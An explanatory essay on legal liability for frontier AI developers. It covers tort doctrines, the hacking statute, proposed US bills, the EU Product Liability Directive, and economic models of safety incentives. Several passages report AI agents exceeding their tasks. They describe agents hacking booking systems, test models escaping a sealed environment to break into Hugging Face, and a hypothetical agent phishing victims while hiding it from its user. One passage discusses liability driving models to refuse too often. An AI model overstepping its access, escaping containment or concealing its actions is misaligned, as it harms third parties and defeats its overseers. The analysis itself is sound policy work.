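# Liability for frontier AI developers and its effects on innovation, entry and safety investment

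## What does it mean for an AI developer to be liable, and what is the law now?

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. Frontier AI developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. When they are liable, they must pay the people and businesses harmed by their models. Most of the rules come from tort law, which lets an injured person sue for damages without having had a contract with the defendant. In the United States, judges make most tort law case by case, and each state has its own version. Legislatures can change it by statute, and in 2025 and 2026 members of Congress proposed several bills that would do so for AI.

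Much of the dispute over those bills is about incentives. A company's liability exposure is the damages and legal costs it can expect to pay for harm its product causes. This exposure gives companies a reason to spend money on testing and safeguards, but it may also lead them to hold back useful products or stay out of the market. Both effects depend on details of the law that tend to be missing from public debate, such as what a victim must prove and whether lost income counts as harm.

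### One accident under four legal rules

Suppose a travel agency runs an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) built on a frontier developer's model. An employee tells it to get a client into a sold-out hotel. The agent finds a flaw in the hotel's booking system, breaks in, deletes another guest's reservation and corrupts the database. The hotel, which has no relationship with the agency or the developer, takes no bookings for two days. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a similar, smaller case in which an Australian user's agent allegedly hacked a booking system to get him into a full fitness class and bumped someone else out.

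The hotel's strongest claim is negligence, which makes a defendant liable only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan concluded in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. The hotel would have to show that the developer fell short of what a careful company would have done, for instance by never testing how readily the model breaks into systems. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that judges treat a breach of a safety statute, or a failure to follow the industry's own standards, as strong evidence of negligence. Frontier AI has few such settled standards, so the hotel's case is harder to prove and the developer's exposure is harder to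 predict.

Under strict liability, a developer is liable however careful it was. The hotel would have to prove that the model caused the damage, and the developer would pay even if it had run every test known to the field. Common-law courts already apply strict liability to a few "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area or keeping wild animals. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how much the activity is worth to society, and how common it is in the community.

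In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (July 2026), the Duke law professor Porcaro argued for putting advanced AI in this category. The courts' own test gives the argument some support, because only a handful of firms train frontier models and a model that can mount cyberattacks by itself poses an unusual risk. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are reluctant to expand the category, and that they usually decline to hold a maker strictly liable for a dangerous object once it has left the maker's control. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. Most courts probably will regard it as useful, given how many people now use these models every day.

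Product liability law holds sellers liable for harm caused by defective design, manufacture or warnings. Lawyers often call it strict, though in most states it mixes strict rules with rules that closely resemble negligence. It is attractive to the hotel because it focuses on the product. An agent that breaks into computers when asked to book a room looks defective, whatever the developer's staff did or failed to do.

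Product liability may not apply to AI models because it covers products, and software may not count as one. Courts have traditionally separated products from services, and a model that customers use over the internet has features of both. In 2024, Van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on whether software is a product, and the most common answer was no unless the software was part of a physical object. A federal court in Florida has since allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed, but according to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly settled the question. State courts have final authority over state tort law, so developers could face product liability in some states and only negligence claims in others.

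### Who could sue whom, and where the claims break down

Even if the hotel sues the developer in negligence, its claim can fail at several points. The hotel may never find out that an AI system was involved, let alone which one. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, reports that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests, and that two of the three had not noticed.

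Liability also depends on the kind of loss, because negligence law covers bodily injury and property damage much more readily than purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan calls one result the "remedial black-hole problem": if a developer's carelessness leads a model to defraud a consumer, the consumer has no claim under existing doctrine, because the developer owed no duty to guard against purely financial loss. The hotel has a stronger claim if a judge treats its corrupted database as damaged property. If the agent had only locked the staff out for two days and left everything intact, the hotel might well be unable to recover damages for the lost bookings.

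Courts also generally refuse damages for injuries that the defendant could not have foreseen. Legal experts quoted in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect that as hacking incidents become more frequent, plaintiffs will find it easier to argue that the next one was foreseeable. After the disclosures of summer 2026, a frontier developer would struggle to convince a jury that it could not have foreseen an agent breaking into a computer.

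Proving carelessness may be less difficult than it seems, even when a company's systems are opaque to its own engineers. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that fact without examining the software. Ramakrishnan wants courts to adopt a similar general rule for AI. When a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, the victim could put the case to a jury with no other evidence of carelessness. This is still a proposal, so for now the hotel must expect to pay for expert witnesses and a long search through the developer's documents.

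The hotel would argue that the travel agency, as the deployer, was careless in how it used the AI agent, either by giving it too much access or by failing to supervise it. The agency has a decent defense if it bought a mainstream product and used it as the developer intended. Vicarious liability makes employers answer for wrongs their employees commit, but an AI agent is not a legal person and cannot commit a wrong. Some scholars want to extend the doctrine to AI, though Ramakrishnan thinks doing so raises serious conceptual problems.

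The employee who typed the request is the easiest defendant if the request was to break in, and a poor one otherwise. An agency that has paid the hotel may then sue the developer, but a contract usually restricts such a claim, since a seller can limit by agreement much of what it owes its own customers. The hotel did not sign that contract, so its terms do not bind the hotel. Strangers' claims therefore matter more to a developer's exposure than you would expect from their number, because the developer cannot limit them by contract.

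A recent California statute generally bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping civil liability solely on the ground that the system acted autonomously, according to Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026). The hotel would still have to prove carelessness, causation and a recoverable loss.

### The intent requirement in the hacking law

The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), is a criminal law that also lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue for compensation, including for business losses that are hard to recover under negligence law. It seems to fit the hotel's situation, but a violation requires a guilty state of mind. The core offences apply to a person who *intentionally* gains access to a computer without authorization, or who *knowingly* transmits code in order to cause damage. Congress wrote those words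 with human hackers in mind, and Cohen and colleagues report that, as of August 2026, no court had decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

The user's instruction therefore matters a great deal. If the employee told the agent to hack the hotel, Alston & Bird expect courts to treat the agent as a burglar's tool and the employee as the burglar. If the instruction was vague, such as "get the room whatever it takes", the dispute would be over whether a break-in was so predictable that giving the instruction amounted to knowing participation. A company that deliberately avoids learning how its agents get results may also be liable, because courts can treat "willful blindness" as knowledge. If neither the developer nor the user expected a break-in, and neither had ignored earlier warnings, intent is very difficult to prove.

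The most important real case is harder still because it involved no customer. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, with some safeguards reduced, in an environment sealed off except for one link to the outside. The models found a flaw in that link, reached the open internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They carried out roughly 17,000 actions in under two days, with no person directing them. Product liability is hard to apply to such a case because it attaches to commercial sale or distribution. Ramakrishnan counts internal use among the main gaps in that body of law, together with stolen models and many open-source releases.

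Cohen and colleagues think the CFAA might cover the Hugging Face incident. One clause applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and *recklessly* causes damage. A prosecutor could argue that it was reckless to run a model built for finding exploits with its safeguards off and a path to the internet. They cite the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program spread across university and military networks in 1988 and did harm without further direction from him. The weak point in this argument is that the clause still requires the access itself to be intentional. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, but nothing public suggests that OpenAI's staff meant their model to enter Hugging Face's. Courts may be more flexible in civil cases. A federal judge has already applied computer-access law to a shopping agent that kept entering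 customers' Amazon accounts after Amazon had forbidden it, although that ruling is under appeal.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, said that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "And yet no one could be liable under current law" (reported by Bloomberg and quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). This is close to right for criminal law. It goes too far for tort law if it means that a victim never has a claim, since a careless developer can owe damages for a break-in that nobody intended. It does hold in tort where the developer was careful, or where the loss is only money.

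### Bessent, Amodei and two kinds of exemption

The Trump administration has made existing liability law central to its AI policy, as an alternative to new regulation. On 15 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", and warned lawmakers against exempting AI companies from liability. A week later, *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reported comments Bessent had made to the television channel CNBC. He said that the AI laboratories had announced a ten per cent chance of destroying the world and then asked the government for a "liability shield". He also said that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

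The request that set this off was for an antitrust waiver. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the leading laboratories to slow down together. Antitrust law forbids rivals to coordinate, so competitors who agree to slow down risk breaking it. Amodei therefore asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers* (Wright, 2026) sets that request beside Bessent's testimony. Such a waiver would protect companies from a charge of collusion but would not affect the hotel's claim or Hugging Face's. OpenAI's policy chief said the company did not think it needed a waiver.

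Bessent's suspicion had some basis elsewhere. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill to limit developers' liability for very large harms, which is a liability shield in the ordinary sense. But that was one company supporting one state bill months earlier, whereas Bessent attributed the request to the laboratories as a group and tied it to the September warnings. The fair objections to Amodei's waiver concern market power, not who pays for an accident. The main one is that a few dominant companies might use safety talks to set the terms of competition.

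### Three bills in Congress

If the administration wants to rely on liability, it will also have to deal with the gaps in current law. Three bills would fill those gaps in different ways, but none had become law by mid-October 2026.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, sponsored by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, would amend the CFAA and deals only with hacking. According to a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator, the person or business running the agent, would be liable for going ahead knowing that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases. Victims presumably could too, since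 the CFAA's existing civil clause lets anyone who suffers a loss sue.

According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley described the plan beforehand as liability for "reckless" design. Recklessness normally means going ahead despite a known risk, but the developer's standard uses "should have known" and "reasonable safeguards", which are terms from negligence law. Negligence is much easier to prove. A criminal penalty for it would be unusually severe, and Murphy has spoken of prison for executives. The hotel would benefit because it would no longer have to show that anyone intended the break-in, and its lost bookings would count.

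Accounts of the bill's status differ. Hawley's press release of 1 October 2026, carried by Targeted News Service, says the senators "announced" it. LaCasse wrote of plans to introduce it in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, while Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that it had been introduced. Hawley does not have his party's support. At a hearing he chaired on 30 September, most of the other Republicans stressed competition with China, and Joni Ernst of Iowa said the country must keep innovating.

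Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has gone further with a draft called the CLAIM Act. Stanciuc reports that it would impose strict liability, making developers liable for harm even where they took reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) explains that it would help third parties like the hotel. Trahan released it as a discussion draft on 7 October 2026, and Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* likewise describes it as draft legislation that she had "floated". At the Senate hearing a week earlier, Paul Ohm of Georgetown University also recommended strict liability, but by LaCasse's account only for serious physical injury or death from an AI-related cyber incident, so the hotel would recover nothing under his version.

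The oldest and most detailed of the three is the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Richard Durbin introduced as S. 2937 on 29 September 2025 (Stone, 2025, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*). It would end the argument about software by classing AI systems as products. A developer would be liable for careless design, careless instructions or warnings, and breaking an express promise about the product. It would also be strictly liable, however much care it had taken, for a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" at the time of sale or distribution.

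That mixture is milder than the word "strict" suggests. To win on the design claim, a victim would normally have to prove that the developer could have adopted a reasonable alternative design that reduced the risk. For a model whose behaviour emerges from training, that could mean hiring experts to show that a different training method would have worked. The bill eases this burden in two ways: a victim need not show an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", and a court may infer a defect from an accident of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. Its definition of harm includes financial loss and emotional distress, so it would largely eliminate the black hole that Ramakrishnan describes. The bill has no size test, and its definition of an AI system is broad enough to cover a small startup's software as well as a frontier model.

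Deployers would get considerable protection. The travel agency would be liable as if it were the developer if it had substantially modified the agent or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, a court would have to dismiss the agency from the case on request, as long as the developer was subject to the court's authority and able to pay. If the developer was bankrupt, or abroad and beyond the court's authority, the agency would be liable in its place. Developers could not use their contracts to limit this liability unreasonably.

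Read literally, though, the bill's enforcement section does not let the hotel sue. It gives the right to sue to the US attorney general, state attorneys general, and an "individual" or a class of individuals, so a hacked business would depend on an attorney general to bring a case. The drafters may have intended to cover companies, since elsewhere the bill defines a claimant as any "person", including corporations, and its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer". Hugging Face would have the same problem. It would also have trouble using the strict-liability ground, which depends on the product's condition at sale or distribution, because OpenAI's test involved neither.

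Separate talks among Senate leaders could affect all three bills. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a duty of care that would require developers of the most advanced models to design against catastrophic risks. Their bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had not yet published any text, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether the override would extend to ordinary tort suits in state courts. If it did, the hotel could lose the only claim it can rely on today.

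### The European Union

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims bring claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's law therefore still governs claims based on fault.

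The EU did complete a second measure, the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until the same date to write it into national law. The directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, a question that American courts have left open. The only general exception is for free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. A victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. Courts can presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court order. They can also do so if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that a defect is likely.

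The directive gives a person injured by an AI product a clearer path to compensation than anything in American law. The hotel could not use it, because only natural persons can claim and the directive excludes property used exclusively for business and data used for professional purposes. The hotel would have to fall back on national negligence law, much as it would in the United States. If the agent had wiped the family photographs from a guest's laptop, however, the guest could sue the developer under the new rules. A developer can defend itself by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, which is a promising argument for a company whose models behave in ways that nobody yet fully understands. Member states can remove that defence under certain conditions, so a developer's exposure for the same model may differ from one European country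 to the next.

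## How is liability supposed to change a developer's choices?

Damages arrive after the harm, often years after. Liability can make AI safer only if developers expect to pay and act differently beforehand. Economists study this effect with a simple model of accidents, much of which comes from Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, begins with a company whose activity can injure strangers. The company spends an amount x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, though each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. An accident does harm H. The total cost to society is then

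x + p(x)H,

which is the money spent on safety plus the expected harm. The best level of care makes this sum as small as possible. It usually leaves some risk, because at some point another dollar of testing prevents less than a dollar of expected harm.

### How much to spend on safety

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that could cause a $10 billion disaster, say by disabling a region's power grid. The developer can do no extra safety work, spend $50 million on extra testing, or spend $120 million on testing and safeguards.

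| Safety spending | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Total cost | Developer's cost if victims recover 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2% | $200 million | $200 million | $120 million |
| $50 million | 1% | $100 million | $150 million | $110 million |
| $120 million | 0.2% | $20 million | $140 million | $132 million |

The third option is best for society. A developer that must pay for all the harm faces the costs in the "total cost" column, so it also picks the third option, without a regulator telling it to. Moving from the second option to the third costs $70 million and removes $80 million of expected harm, a net gain of only $10 million.

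If victims recover only 60% of their losses, the developer's cheapest choice is the second option, and society is $10 million worse off. In this example, the developer buys the full set of safeguards only if it expects to pay at least 87.5 cents of every dollar of harm, and it spends nothing on safeguards if it expects to pay less than 50 cents. Shortfalls of that size are plausible because a victim's claim can fail at many points under current law, and a company may also lack the money to pay a $10 billion judgment.

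The model also assumes that the developer knows p(x). A developer that underestimates every probability by 40% makes the same choice as one that pays 60% of the damages. If it thinks the risk is a tenth of its true size, it spends nothing on safety, even if it would have to pay all the damages. This is a serious weakness for frontier AI, where informed people's estimates of the risks differ by far more than a factor of ten. Liability may also make the problem worse. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, even though society relies heavily on developers to find them.

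The example so far assumes strict liability. Under negligence, a court sets a standard of care, and a developer that meets it owes nothing. If the court sets the standard at $120 million, the developer complies, because spending only $50 million would cost it $150 million once expected damages are included. The two rules therefore produce the same level of care, a result that Shavell credits to a 1973 paper by Brown.

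When victims recover less than their full losses, negligence preserves a developer's incentive to take care better than strict liability does, because a developer that meets the standard of care owes nothing. In the example, the developer takes that care under negligence only if victims recover more than 70% of their losses, compared with a threshold of 87.5% under strict liability.

Negligence requires courts to establish more than strict liability does, though. Besides the harm and who caused it, a court must work out the best level of care and find out what the company did. Courts cannot include precautions they are unable to observe in the standard, so negligence gives the company no legal reason to take them. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. An AI developer's equivalent might be how closely its engineers read the records of a model's test runs. Strict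 liability gives the developer a reason to do this kind of work well, because the developer pays for the accidents that careless work causes.

Victims can often reduce the risk too. A hotel can fix the flaw in its booking system before an AI agent finds it. If the developer had to pay for every break-in regardless, the hotel would have less reason to fix the flaw, so under the usual form of strict liability in these models, the defendant avoids liability if the victim was careless.

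### Whether to release the model at all

The example so far has assumed that the developer will release the model whatever the liability rule. Suppose the developer expects a profit of $130 million before safety and liability costs, and the release would also bring $100 million of benefit to people who pay the developer nothing, such as patients who get a new drug sooner because a laboratory used the model. Society would gain $90 million from the release, which is $230 million of benefits minus $140 million for safeguards and remaining harm. Under strict liability, however, the developer would bear the full $140 million and collect only $130 million. It would lose $10 million, so it would not release the model.

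A negligence rule that requires the $120 million precaution gives a better result. The developer buys the safeguards and owes nothing if a disaster follows, so it goes ahead with the release and makes $10 million. Society gets its $90 million. The victims bear the remaining $20 million of expected harm and have no claim.

Without the $100 million of benefit to others, the developer would still make $10 million under the same negligence rule and would still release the model, but society would lose $10 million. Strict liability would correctly prevent this release.

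Economists call the second decision a choice of activity level: how much of a risky activity to do, rather than how carefully to do it. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that negligence controls care but leaves the activity level too high. Under negligence, a driver who always takes due care never pays for an accident, so he will go for a drive on a whim even though each trip puts pedestrians at some risk. For a business, the same effect works through prices. Careful taxi drivers owe nothing to the pedestrians they hit, so their fares can leave out the cost of those accidents. The fares are too low, people take too many taxis, and more pedestrians get hurt. Under strict liability, fares would rise by the expected cost of the accidents and demand would fall.

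Let b(z) be a company's benefit from carrying out its activity z times, and let x* be the best level of care. Society does best when the benefit of one more unit of activity, b′(z), equals x* + p(x*)H, where p(x*)H is the expected harm that remains after the company has taken every precaution the law requires. Under negligence, the company continues until b′(z) equals x* alone, because care is its only cost. The expected harm it leaves out is $20 million in the example, and would be $100 million if the best known safeguards left a 1% chance of disaster.

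The activity-level argument is therefore strongest for technologies that remain dangerous even when handled carefully. Frontier AI may well be one of them, since nobody yet has a reliable way to stop a capable model from misbehaving, however much they spend.

In principle, courts could close the gap by treating an unjustified release as careless. Shavell suggests that they rarely do this because they would find it hard to determine either the ideal or the actual amount of an activity.

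### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, bases his case for strict liability on how narrowly courts judge whether someone took enough care. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he observes that when an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people or could have been made in a lighter car. Weil expects courts to be just as narrow with AI, checking whether the developer used well-established safety techniques but not whether it should have built a system with such abilities at all, given how little anyone knows about controlling it.

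If that is right, a developer could release a model that nobody knows how to make safe, follow every customary practice, and owe nothing for the harm it causes. Weil adds in *Liability for AI Harms*, a Cognitive Revolution interview, that product liability would not help much, because it usually requires showing that a reasonable alternative design existed, and none exists for an unsolved technical problem. American law has moved in this direction since 1998, when the American Law Institute, whose guidance judges often follow, recommended weighing a design's risks against its usefulness.

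Weil's prediction about the courts is plausible but uncertain. A court cannot sensibly review millions of car trips, but a few executives make a single decision to release a frontier model, usually with documents showing what they knew, and that is much easier to put before a jury. Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence, assumes that the law can apply to such decisions, and says that releasing a model that can conduct cyberattacks by itself demands more caution and a stronger justification than releasing a weaker one. A jury seems more likely to second-guess a release than the earlier decision to train the model, though no court has yet ruled on either kind of decision.

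Weil also argues that strict liability does not require agreement about how dangerous AI is. A regulator that writes safety rules in advance must first settle that question, and experts are far from agreeing on it. Under strict liability, what a company pays depends on the harm that occurs, and the company, which knows its own systems best, decides which precautions are worth buying. This is an advantage over detailed regulation, but the developer then has to judge the risk, which is just as hard. A company convinced that its models are safe will spend too little on precautions until an accident proves it wrong, which is acceptable if the first accidents are small.

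The argument for liability is strongest when the harm falls on people who are not the developer's customers. A customer who suffers from a bad model can switch to a competitor, so the developer has a commercial reason to protect customers even without liability. The hotel in the earlier example was never a customer, so it has no business to withdraw. Its losses affect the developer's decisions only if the law makes the developer pay for them.

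A bill that Weil helped design, Rhode Island's SB 358, would impose strict liability in a fairly narrow set of cases. In Weil's example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities. It hides this from the user. Today the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that the developer neglected and that would have prevented the theft. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the victims proved that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it.

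For torts that require intent or knowledge, the bill lets a jury presume that the agent had the state of mind the jury would infer from the same conduct by a human. The developer can try to rebut this presumption.

A rule like this avoids some of the excesses of general strict liability. A developer would not be liable when a criminal used its model to write emails faster, since the criminal intended the harm. But developers would have reason to hesitate before releasing an agent whose behaviour they cannot predict.

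### A charge on novelty, or a reward for safer designs

The usual objection to strict liability is that it acts as a tax on innovation. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, argues in *How Should AI Liability Work* that who bears liability has shaped American innovation as a whole. The first launch example illustrates the economic reasoning behind the objection, because the developer had to bear all the costs of its model while much of the benefit went to other people.

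Ramakrishnan thinks this problem is especially severe for frontier models because they have so many uses. If a medical chatbot suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis and the patient dies, the developer would have to pay under strict liability, but it would earn little from the patients whose illnesses the chatbot caught in time. A developer also cannot foresee every way people might misuse or modify a general-purpose model, which makes the risk hard to insure. It might reasonably decide to sell only to businesses, because selling to the public would include selling to people with mental-health problems and would lead to lawsuits.

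The standard answer from supporters of strict liability is that the government should subsidise benefits to others and let strict liability deal with the harm. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, and Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, both give this answer. In the launch example, any grant above $10 million would make the good release profitable again. But the same grant would also make the bad release profitable, even though it has no benefit to others. The government would therefore have to tell the two apart in advance, which is at least as hard as the question negligence courts supposedly cannot answer.

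Ramakrishnan raises a second difficulty. Users may ask a model how much of a common medicine is safe to take, and if the developer has to pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, it will train the model to refuse too often. A general subsidy, however generous, doesn't change this, because the developer receives the same money whether the model answers or refuses. Only a subsidy for particular answers in particular circumstances would work, and no legislature is likely to write one. This seems the strongest part of the case for negligence, but it applies to ordinary helpfulness and is less persuasive against a rule confined to conduct that would be a tort if a person did it.

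Weil also replies that fears of liability discouraging innovation are overblown. If AI is as valuable as its enthusiasts believe, companies will still have strong reasons to invest after paying for the harm they cause. This is surely true of the most profitable products, but it is less convincing for a model whose developer captures only a small part of its value, such as one given away for others to download and study.

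Liability can also encourage innovation by making safety research profitable. Suppose a research team finds a technique that cuts the remaining chance of disaster in the example from 0.2% to 0.05%. Under strict liability, the technique saves the developer $15 million in expected damages on every such release. Under negligence, a developer that already meets the $120 million standard gains nothing from the technique, and the discovery will raise its costs if courts later add the technique to the standard.

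Negligence does reward some safety research. If research cuts the cost of meeting the existing standard from $120 million to $80 million, the developer saves $40 million under either rule. But negligence does not reward progress beyond the standard. This may matter little for ordinary products, because meeting the standard already achieves most of the available safety. The frontier AI field, however, has not yet invented most of the precautions it will need, so the missing reward is a considerable drawback of relying on negligence.

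The theory cannot say whether the charge or the reward is larger, which depends on the product and has to be measured.

### Should the developer pay, or the deployer?

The discussion so far has left out the deployer, a company that often stands between the model and the victim and could catch the model's mistakes. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) uses a mathematical model of this situation to examine who should pay when someone acts on an AI system's hallucination, a confident and plausible answer that is false.

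In an example from the revised draft by De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), a doctor must choose between a safe, established drug and surgery, which is worth more to the doctor but may seriously harm the patient. The doctor can pay for an AI system that recommends one or the other. The recommendation is correct unless the system has hallucinated, in which case it is no better than a coin toss. The doctor can spend time checking the answer, which exposes some hallucinations but not all. A bad outcome harms the doctor's reputation, whoever pays the damages.

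The developer can spend money to make hallucinations rarer, but the doctor cannot see whether it has. Shavell's 1980 paper describes a similar problem with restaurants. If diners know how common food poisoning is in general but cannot tell a clean kitchen from a dirty one, a restaurant that cleans its kitchen cannot charge more, so none of them clean.

De Chiara and colleagues find that if the doctor is liable, the doctor behaves ideally, checking recommendations when that is worth the effort and operating only when the odds justify it. But the developer invests nothing in accuracy, for the same reason that the restaurants do not clean. If the developer is liable, it invests, but less than is ideal because it ignores what better accuracy is worth to the doctor. The doctor then tends to become careless, since the developer will pay. A doctor with little reputation at stake follows every recommendation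 to operate without checking it. If neither is liable, the doctor is careless and the developer invests nothing in accuracy.

Whether it is better to make the doctor or the developer liable depends on how reliable the technology already is. When a favourable recommendation is too unreliable to follow blindly but good enough to be useful after a check, making the doctor liable can be better, because the checking is worth more than the developer's investment. Above a certain level of reliability, checking is no longer worth the trouble, and making the developer liable is always better because it at least keeps the developer improving the system. The figures in De Chiara and colleagues' numerical illustration imply that the switch comes when about 65% of the system's answers rest on sound information. The inputs are invented, so that number is no guide to real hospitals, but the result does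 indicate that the case for developer liability grows stronger as AI models improve.

In the same model, better human oversight can lead to a worse AI system. When the doctor does not check, a liable developer improves accuracy until the cost of the next improvement reaches qH/2, where q is the chance that surgery would prove harmful and H is the damage. When the doctor checks and catches a share m of the hallucinations, this threshold falls to (1 − m)qH/2. If doctors catch 80% of the errors, the developer's incentive to prevent them drops by 80%. Sometimes the loss of accuracy outweighs the benefit of the added oversight, and society is worse off.

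De Chiara and colleagues also consider a compromise: the doctor is liable unless they checked the answer, in which case the developer pays. This gives both parties a reason to make an effort, and it removes most of the remaining cases for making the doctor liable. But doctors would check too much, sometimes only to protect themselves. They would also have to prove in court that they had checked, and sometimes what they had found.

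The model fits professional advice better than autonomous agents. A doctor can review one diagnosis, but the travel agency's employee could hardly have reviewed every step the agent took in the hotel's computers. When checking is not worth the effort, making the deployer liable never improves the outcome in the model. That supports the approach of the AI LEAD Act, which would generally let deployers out of a case and leave the developer to pay. However, the model leaves out some ways a deployer can be careless, such as giving an agent access to systems it does not need.

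The case for developer liability also depends on the assumption that buyers cannot see how accurate a system is. De Chiara and colleagues show that if buyers could see this, making the deployer liable would be ideal, because deployers would pay more for accurate systems to avoid damages and the developer would invest in accuracy to charge that higher price. Reliable public testing of AI models would therefore weaken the case for developer liability, at least for errors that tests can measure. Their model also assumes that there is only one developer and that both it and the deployer can always pay damages in full. De Chiara and colleagues leave to later research how liability affects the entry of new developers and whether competition would lead developers to invest more in accuracy.

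## What happens when the harm is larger than the company can pay?

The developer in the example could pay for the whole $10 billion disaster. If it owned less than that, it would go bankrupt and the victims would share whatever it had. Because of limited liability, the shareholders would lose only their investment. A developer with $1 billion in assets would lose the same amount in a $10 billion disaster as in a $1 billion one, so it will choose its precautions as if it could cause no more than $1 billion in harm.

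The effect is the same as when victims recover only part of their losses, except that the share the company expects to pay now depends on its assets. Under strict liability, the earlier thresholds of 50 and 87.5 cents per dollar of harm become assets of $5 billion and $8.75 billion. A developer with less than $5 billion spends nothing on safety, one with between $5 billion and $8.75 billion spends $50 million, and one with more than $8.75 billion buys the full $120 million of safeguards.

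| Developer's assets | Safety spending it chooses | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected cost | Expected harm left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0 | 2% | $20 million | $180 million |
| $6 billion | $50 million | 1% | $110 million | $40 million |
| $10 billion or more | $120 million | 0.2% | $140 million | $0 |

Economists call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages. The term is a little misleading, because the $6 billion developer would lose everything in a disaster and still spends too little on safeguards. Negligence again helps somewhat by lowering the threshold for the full safeguards to $7 billion. But neither rule gives a poor developer a reason to make a disaster smaller. A company with only $3 billion gains nothing from a shutdown system that would hold the damage to $5 billion, because it would lose everything either way.

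### The advantage of having little to lose

Liability therefore deters rich companies more than poor ones. In the earlier launch example, a release earned $130 million before safety and liability costs, which was too little for a rich developer to go ahead under strict liability. An entrant with $1 billion would expect to pay only $20 million in damages, so it would make $110 million from the same release. The model would still be released, but with no safeguards and ten times the risk.

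This complicates the claim that liability protects incumbents. Legal bills can still hurt a small entrant more than a large incumbent, but the entrant has less to lose from damages. For example, *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) calls AI legal advice a classic judgment-proof problem because many providers are early-stage companies with limited funds.

Rich companies can get some of the same advantage by moving dangerous work into a separate company with few assets, or by selling it to one. In a 1990 study of small firms in hazardous industries, Ringleb and Wiggins argued that the risk of very large liabilities leads companies to split off the hazardous stages of production. Small firms may do such work for other reasons, such as specialisation, so their presence alone is weak evidence that companies are avoiding liability. A later study looked at the 67 largest American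 chemical groups. Only 6% of their 7,400 sites were heavy polluters, and most of those were far from the parent in the corporate structure, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries*. This pattern may also have other explanations, so it too is weak evidence on its own.

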